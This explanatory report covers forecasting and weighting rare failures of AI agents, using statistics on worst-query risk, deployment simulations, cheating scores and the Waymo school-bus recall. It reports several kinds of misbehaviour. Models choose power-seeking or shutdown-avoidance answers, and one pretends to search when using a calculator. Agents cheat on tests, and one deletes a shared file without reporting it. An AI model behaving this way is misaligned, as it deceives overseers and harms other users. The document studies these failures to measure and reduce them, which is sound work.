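| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

The straight line is expected because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution, and the Gumbel type produces a straight line here. Jones and colleagues argue informally that language models should fit that type, but the main support for the line is that it often matched their data.

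They use the line to forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries in a deployment. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 19%.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the line in the example gives about one query in 5.4 million.
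- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

### Accuracy in simulated deployments

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information on 19 topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic, from which the researchers drew small test sets and much larger "deployment" sets. They then compared forecasts from the small sets with results from the large ones. They mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which they could compute from the model's internal probabilities without repeated sampling.

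The forecasts of worst-query risk used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. A simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

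Jones and colleagues give the average errors on a logarithmic scale. The next table converts them into factors. A factor of 6 means the forecast was typically six times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | about 50 | about 240 |
| Behaviour frequency | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | about 20 | about 330 |

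Although 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten, the typical error was a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so the average error in worst-query risk was less than two percentage points. The typical error was about five times smaller with 1,000 test queries than with 100.

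The researchers also tested whether models would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 sets of written instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. For questions where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points. Their method's advantage was smaller in these cases, where a company would most need a forecast.

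### Why a new case type defeats the forecast

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in these experiments because the researchers drew both from the same pool.

The forecast can be too low if customers bring a kind of problem that the test didn't include. Suppose the line in the example describes an agent's familiar cases, but a new kind of fraud appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and the agent fails half of these cases. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The forecast would then put the chance of failure on the worst of 10,000 queries at 6.6%, when the true figure is at least 50%. In 2.3 million conversations, about 230 customers would report the new fraud, and the agent would fail about 115 of them.

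If the test contains no cases of the new fraud, an agent that handles it perfectly and an agent that always fails it can have the same test scores. Any method that uses only those scores will then give both agents the same forecast, however it draws the line. A bigger test helps if the fraud already exists, but not if it starts after the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the problem also occurs with real queries. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, a forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times (1.8 orders of magnitude) too low for a deployment of only 2,050 prompts. They chose that example to illustrate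 a large error, but eight of the 40 sets they examined had larger underestimates.

One way to improve these forecasts is to change the model itself. The training repeatedly splits a set of tasks into a small test and a large deployment, and adjusts the model to make the forecast more accurate. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in the two main experiments. But in one run without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of the model revealing a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also requires examples of the rare kind of task, so it can't prepare a model for a kind that nobody has seen.

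Even without a new case type, ten points may be too few to fit the line accurately. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but by chance alone, its true rarity could be anywhere from about 1 in 270 to 1 in 40,000 (a 95% range). Schwarzer and Niekum show that this noise tends to make ten-point forecasts too high, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' forecasts being too low only 34% of the time. The true relationship may also curve in either direction beyond the range of the test.

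Forecasting also requires a way to recognise the behaviour. Searching for one sentence misses answers that give the same information in other words, and a grader that assesses meaning also makes mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers, a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour will appear about 100 times more likely to do so. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

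### Making rare failures easier to sample

Estimating small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. They create the altered model by changing the original's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. If *p(x)* is the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, *q(x)* is the altered model's, and *h(x)* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

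(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose the original model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a harmful answer and the altered model has a 1 in 10 chance, with each harmful answer 10,000 times as likely under the altered model. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is (50 × 1/10,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would almost certainly produce no harmful answers.

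In experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues also used the results to predict the worst risk among unseen queries, and the predictions were good. But they randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test and deployment sets, so for most deployment queries, the test included other rewordings of the same request. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which most companies that buy an agent don't have.

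Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to the questions instead of the answers. They took several school maths problems, generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and found that failures were concentrated in a few versions. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. Their software learns which values cause failures, samples those more often and reweights the results. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. It could also distinguish two models that were both over 99.9% accurate, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

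A company could do something similar by varying the order, payment method and account history in simulated refund requests. The result would apply only to the variations the company thought to include.

A third approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of random prompts make a model write unusually long answers, and 10% of prompts like those make it write extremely long ones, then 1% of random prompts produce extremely long answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) chain such stages in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models produce excessively long or repetitive text, using as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. However, their software builds prompts from random numbers, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

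### Simulated deployment and a check against real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of how a model will misbehave with what happened after its release. Researchers at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

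The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming no change from the previous model's rate, partly because many rates had barely changed.

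The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. A customer service agent also relies heavily on tools, so a company that simulates its own deployment can expect similar errors unless its copies of the billing and order systems are accurate.

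Williams and colleagues found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 after release, but their audit was designed to detect only kinds that occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies, or about 69 in 2.3 million. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. Oversampling riskier conversations and then correcting for it could help, but not if a new product leads customers to make requests that don't appear in the old conversations.

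Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after launch, using the highest elicitation probability so far as a warning sign. A company could refit the line every week to a fresh sample of conversations, so that new types of cases can enter the test. With 1,000 conversations a week, the company would still need an average of ten weeks to sample the first case of a fraud that appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations.

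## How much weight rare failures should get

Audits and forecasts give a company a failure rate for each case type, but the company still has to decide how much each rate should count. In the example where an agent and human staff handle the same mix of cases, the agent fails slightly less often overall but fails on half of the urgent cases. A manager who chooses between them is applying a weighting rule, even if it isn't written down. One who counts every failure equally would choose the agent, while one who worries more about stolen cards would choose the staff.

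### Six rules applied to the example

The table applies six rules to the example. As before, *w* is a case type's share of all cases, *f* is its failure rate and *n* is the number of case types. The severity weight *c* is again 1 for routine failures, 5 for complicated ones and 50 for urgent ones. The severity weights and the 15% limit in the last row are illustrative.

| Rule | Calculation | Agent | Staff |
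|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Σ w f | 6.35% | 6.58% |
| Equal weight per case type | (1/n) Σ f | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| Worst case type | largest f | 50% | 12% |
| Expected cost per case | Σ w c f | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Worst 1% of cases | mean cost of the costliest 1% | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Separate limit | urgent f must be at most 15% | Over the limit | Within the limit |

Only the frequency rule favours the agent.

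Frequency, equal weight and expected cost are all weighted sums of the same three failure rates. The urgent failure rate gets 1% of the total weight under frequency, 33% under equal weight and 27% under expected cost.

### Frequency and equal weights

Under the frequency rule, every customer counts once and the best option is the one that fails the fewest people. The rule assumes that every failure is equally bad, so nobody has to judge how serious each one is. This works well when all failures are about equally easy to fix, but it also means that a wrong due date counts as much as an unstopped theft.

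Weighting every case type equally keeps a rare type visible in the score even if nobody can agree on how serious its failures are. It also keeps changes in the mix of cases from affecting the score. If routine questions double in December, the score stays the same as long as the agent's performance on each type does.

The main objection is that the score depends on how the company divides its cases. Suppose an analyst splits the routine cases into separate rows for due dates, receipts, address changes and so on, with the same failure rates in every row. The agent and the staff tie with 43 routine rows, and the agent wins with 44, although the service has not changed. A payment company could easily have that many kinds of routine question.

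Weighting the rows equally also sets severity weights that nobody chose. In the original three-row version, an urgent failure counts as much as 90 routine failures, and a complicated failure counts as much as 10 routine ones, because those cases are rarer. A rare but trivial request, such as one for a paper invoice, would get extra weight for the same reason.

### Cheating rates averaged over 25 scenarios

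In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests of AI models. This safety ranking includes a cheating score for 20 models, which is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 equally weighted scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

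Each of the 25 scenarios counts for 4% of the score. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, the same as an agent that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could keep the first agent away from the kind of work where it cheats, but it would have to monitor the second in all its work.

A very low score limits how bad any one scenario can be. GPT-6.2 Astra can't have cheated in more than 20% of the runs in any scenario, because 20% in one scenario and zero in the rest already averages 0.8%. A model that scores 4.1% could have cheated in every run of one scenario.

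The score also leaves out severity. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. That run counts the same as one in which an agent fools a scoring program and harms nobody.

Gray Swan also publishes results for each of its 11 test environments, so a buyer can look for the one closest to its own use. Those results will be noisier than the pooled score, whose interval for Claude Opus 5.5 already runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

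### The worst case type

A company can instead judge each option by its highest failure rate. This protects the customers who fare worst and doesn't require severity weights. The agent would be judged by its 50% failure rate on urgent cases, however well it handled the others.

However, the highest of many rates depends partly on chance. In the earlier example of 40 case types with ten audits each, if an agent failed 8% of cases in every type, there would still be about a four in five chance that at least one type showed three or more failures. A company that followed the rule literally would focus on a different "worst" type every month.

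Following the rule can also harm many people to help a few. Suppose an update lowers the agent's urgent failure rate from 50% to 49% but raises its routine failure rate from 5% to 40%. The highest failure rate falls, so the update counts as an improvement under the rule. In 100,000 cases, the update would prevent 10 urgent failures and cause 31,500 routine ones.

### Expected cost and severity weights

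Expected cost reflects both how often each kind of failure happens and how bad it is. It also makes the tradeoff explicit, so other people can challenge it. With costs of 1, 5 and 50, urgent cases make up 69% of the agent's expected cost but only 1% of its work.

People will disagree about how bad each failure is. Some may say an unstopped theft is 20 times as bad as a wrong due date, and others 500 times. Customers and companies may also disagree, because a theft that costs a customer $2,000 may leave the company with only a phone call to handle. Some people would refuse to put an injury on the same scale as a late fee.

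Often they don't have to agree on a number. In every 1,000 cases, the agent has 9 fewer routine failures than the staff, 2.7 more complicated ones and 4 more urgent ones. If a routine failure costs 1, a complicated one costs *k* and an urgent one costs *c*, the staff have the lower expected cost when

2.7k + 4c > 9

If complicated failures get the same weight as routine ones, the staff do better once the weight on an urgent failure exceeds about 1.6. Anyone who thinks a theft is at least twice as bad as a wrong due date should therefore choose the staff, without having to decide whether the right weight is 20 or 500. If complicated failures get a weight of 5, the staff do better even if urgent failures get a weight of zero.

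The exact weight matters when the agent and the staff are closer in performance. If the agent failed 12% of urgent cases instead of 50%, the staff would be the better choice only if an urgent failure were more than about 32 times as bad as a routine one. Someone who considered it 20 times as bad would choose the agent, and someone who considered it 50 times as bad would choose the staff.

To set the weights, a company can start with how much money and time the customer loses to each kind of failure. It can then ask customers and experienced staff to compare specific failures, for example by saying how many wrong due dates they would accept to prevent one theft. It should set the weights before seeing the results, so that a manager who favours one option can't pick weights that make it score best.

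### The costliest 1% of cases

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average cost of the worst cases, here the costliest 1%. For the agent, urgent failures at a cost of 50 make up half of that 1% and complicated failures at 5 make up the other half, so the average is 27.5. For the staff, urgent failures make up only a tenth of the worst 1%, and the average is 9.5.

The general formula for the costliest share *α* of cases is

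CVaR = t + (1/α) × average of max(L − t, 0)

where *L* is the cost of a case and *t* is the cost at the edge of the worst group. The edge is 5 for both the agent and the staff. In 0.5% of the agent's cases, the cost is 45 above that edge, which gives 5 + 100 × 0.005 × 45 = 27.5.

This measure ranks cases by outcome, so it can detect a disaster in an ordinary case type. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's failures on routine cases sends a large refund to a stranger's account, at a cost of 1,000. The failure rate for routine cases stays at 5%, but the average cost of the worst 1% of cases rises from 27.5 to about 32.

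The measure still needs severity weights, and someone also has to choose the cut-off. If the company looks only at the worst 0.1% of cases, the agent and the staff both average 50, because each has enough urgent failures to fill that group. If it looks at all cases, the measure becomes expected cost. The measure also excludes everything outside the chosen group, so the agent could fail every routine case at a cost of 1, and its worst 1% would still average 27.5.

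### Limits that no average can offset

A company can also set a maximum failure rate for certain case types, such as stolen cards, and reject any option that exceeds it, however well that option handles other cases, such as questions about due dates. It can then choose among the remaining options by frequency or expected cost. Managers can enforce such a limit easily.

Aviation uses targets of this kind. US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

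The threshold is hard to choose. A limit of 5% on urgent failures would rule out both the agent and the staff, though the company would still have to pick one of them, and a limit of 60% would rule out neither. The staff's rate of 10% is a natural starting point, but using it assumes that current service is good enough. A limit also gives a team no reason to improve once its failure rate is safely below that limit. And a company needs hundreds of cases or more to verify a strict limit.

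### A safety score outside the overall average

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, used a limit of this kind when they measured the reliability of AI agents. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 research and web-browsing tasks, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers earlier researchers had verified. Each model attempted each task five times. The study has twelve measures in four groups:

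| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | Whether the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is more confident when it is right |
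| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, it improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although the models solved many more tasks. They leave safety out of the score because averaging it with the other three would hide rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They treat any decline in the safety measures as violating a hard constraint, which in effect sets the threshold at the agent's previous performance.

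However, the safety score is itself an average:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A language model rates the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). An agent that causes a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks, like the catastrophic agent in the researchers' example, would get a safety score of 0.99. An agent that causes a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks would get the same score.

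On this scale, the most serious violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. Violations on τ-bench include wrong charges and exposure of personal data, and a customer would hardly consider one leaked account only as bad as four trivial slips. With weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the agent with mild violations would score 0.9996 and the dangerous one would stay at 0.99.

The choice of scale makes a large difference with real incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model rated 38.1% of them minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, and most of the rest negligible. If minor, significant and severe incidents get weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and negligible ones get zero, the severe incidents make up 16% of the total harm. With weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, they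 make up 62%. The site presents the reports as unverified, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so these shares are weak evidence of how often agents cause severe harm.

Even weights that differ by at most a factor of four can change a decision. If the routine, complicated and urgent failures in the example counted as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the staff would score slightly higher than the agent, 0.980 to 0.977. Few readers would guess from those scores, though, that the agent fails half of its urgent cases.

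The severity measure covers only tasks with a violation, so it can make an improved agent look worse, as happened earlier with the "complex disputes". If developers fix three low-severity violations but leave a high-severity one, the average severity rises from 0.44 to 1. The combined safety score avoids this because it also counts the fall in violations.

Rabanser and colleagues report the number of violations at each severity level. The newest leading models broke far fewer rules, high-severity violations were rare, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. A buyer can learn more from those counts than from the safety score. But five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 conversations per model, so a severe violation that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would usually not appear.

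### Whether one customer's gain can offset another's loss

Any rule that adds up failures across customers lets some people's gains offset other people's losses. In 100,000 cases, the agent spares 900 customers a routine failure. If an urgent failure counts 50 times as much as a routine one, that gain would justify 18 additional urgent failures. A customer whose money has just been stolen could fairly object that the better service to those 900 people did nothing for her.

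One answer is that she could have been one of them. Before anyone knows who will have which problem, all customers may face the same 1% chance that their next case is urgent. The option with the lowest expected harm would then be best for all of them. People who buy the same insurance similarly accept that only some of them will ever claim.

This answer depends on customers sharing the risk. If thieves mostly target older people, or the agent mostly fails people who write Hindi in Latin letters, the same customers keep losing while others benefit. A company can check for this by measuring whether failures repeatedly affect the same groups.

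A complete ban on offsetting would be too strict. Keeping the staff also leaves some people worse off, including the 900 customers whose routine questions the agent would have handled properly. Almost any change to a service makes someone worse off, so a company that refused every such change could improve almost nothing.

A middle position allows gains to offset losses of a similar size, but not to outweigh a much graver harm to one person. On this view, faster billing answers for some customers can make up for slower ones for others, but no number of faster billing answers can make up for an untreated asthma attack. Critics reply that people routinely accept such trades. A city that sets its speed limit at 50 km/h instead of 20 accepts some more deaths so that everyone can travel faster.

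The problem is easier when the losses are financial, because a company that saves money by using an agent can repay a customer's late fee or fraud loss out of the savings. It can't compensate someone who has died. This is a good reason to use expected cost where failures lose people money or time, and to add separate limits where failures can injure or kill.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a strong average safety record but a troubling record in one rare situation, driving around school buses. While announcing a recall in December 2025, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", as quoted in aggregoctt's *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses*. That would mean about 92% fewer such crashes. The comparison is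 Waymo's own, covers only one kind of crash, and comes without mileage or a margin of error.

The recall concerned school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing, and stay stopped until it has finished. The headline metric counts only crashes, so it does not include cars that illegally pass a bus without hitting anyone.

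The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports of an incident in Atlanta the month before (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, about 1.5 a week (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). Five of them came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, according to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

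Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025, describes a defect in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing the corrected software on 17 November.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total confidential, but if it includes the 19 violations Austin had documented by 20 November 2025, at least roughly as many must have happened afterwards.

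Opening an inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) stresses. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. But police don't cite every violation, and that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers at school buses

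Human drivers also pass stopped buses. Austin's schools reported thousands of violations in the 2025–26 school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

This doesn't show that Waymo's cars do better, because there are far more human drivers. Suppose people committed 5,000 violations and Waymo's cars committed 20. Waymo would have the lower rate only if human-driven cars met stopped buses less than 250 times as often as Waymo's did. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that incident counts are not rates without a record of exposure, such as miles driven or tasks attempted. Here, exposure is the number of encounters with stopped buses. Waymo could presumably count its own from its driving logs, and the cameras on Austin's buses could help estimate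 the number for everyone else.

The harm is just as hard to estimate. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Austin had recorded 20 violations by then. By the same logic as the rule of three, 20 violations without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 14% per violation. The true risk is probably far lower, but 20 violations are too few to show that.

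Under the frequency rule, the bus violations would hardly affect a judgement of Waymo, because a twelvefold advantage in pedestrian injuries would outweigh a great many illegal passes that hurt nobody. Weighting failures by expected harm might well favour Waymo too, but nobody could calculate that harm without knowing how often an illegal pass injures a child.

NHTSA's recall process works more like a separate limit. The agency is examining whether the school-bus fix was adequate, and a good record with other pedestrians doesn't show that it was. One practical argument for this approach is that Waymo's cars share the same software, so one correction can remove a fault from thousands of vehicles while keeping the benefits of the rest of their driving. Regulators can't correct thousands of human drivers at once. When a company can fix a rare failure without making anything else worse, it doesn't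 have to weigh that failure against the cars' overall performance.

### Sending urgent cases to people

A company can split its cases between the agent and the staff, giving each type of case to whichever handles it better. The table uses the same failure rates and costs as before.

| Who handles the cases | Overall failure rate | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent handles everything | 6.35% | 0.363 |
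| Staff handle everything | 6.58% | 0.158 |
| Staff take urgent cases, agent the rest | 5.95% | 0.163 |
| Staff take urgent and complicated cases, agent routine ones | 5.68% | 0.149 |

If urgent cases go to people, the overall failure rate is lower than the agent or the staff could achieve alone. The expected cost is still slightly higher than with staff alone, because the agent fails more of the complicated cases. If those also go to people, both the failure rate and the expected cost are lower than with staff alone, so the manager who counts failures and the one who worries about stolen cards can agree on this arrangement.

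These results assume that the software recognises every urgent case. If it recognises 80% and the agent fails half of the rest, 18% of urgent cases fail in total, above the 15% limit. The software would have to recognise at least 87.5% to stay within that limit. The problem would be hard to notice in the overall failure rate, which would rise only from 5.95% to 6.03%. The true failure rate for urgent cases could be higher, because an agent that mistakes a theft for a billing question will probably fail more than half the time.

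The software can catch more urgent cases by flagging more cases, but then staff get more false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of the other cases, staff will see about five false alarms for every urgent case. Customers may then wait longer, and the staff's failure rate on urgent cases may rise above 10%.

Severity weights come back in when the company decides how readily to flag a case. A person lowers the chance of failure in an urgent case from 50% to 10%, so with a cost of 50, sending the case to a person saves 0.4 × 50, or 20. If *p* is the chance that a case is urgent and *h* is the cost of having a person handle it, the company should send the case to a person when

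p × 20 > h

If *h* is 1, it should do so whenever the chance is above 5%. If an urgent failure counted for only 10, the cut-off would be 25%.

People can also get these cases wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board, gives a preliminary account of an incident involving a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

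The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the incident, although School Bus Fleet's headline attributes it to human error. It is clear, however, that the car's software requested human help in an uncertain case and that the help was wrong. A company that sends difficult cases to people should therefore measure how those cases end and check that the people have enough information and time to judge them.

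Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on how it is used. An agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably in the rest may be a useful assistant if a person actually checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

Austin's school district proposed a simpler kind of routing that needs no recognition. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children travel to and from school. In an email on 24 November 2025, NHTSA asked whether Waymo had stopped operating during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's cars were on the road during those hours on 12 January, when the incident with the remote worker happened at about 7:55 a.m.

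A suspension would have prevented Waymo's violations in those hours, but it would also have removed about eight hours of service a day. Some passengers would have travelled in human-driven cars instead, and human drivers also pass stopped school buses. If Waymo's figure for pedestrian injuries also holds at those times of day, this switch could have led to more injuries elsewhere. Whether the suspension would have protected more people than it endangered depends on how often each kind of driver passes a stopped bus, and neither Waymo nor the district has published that rate.
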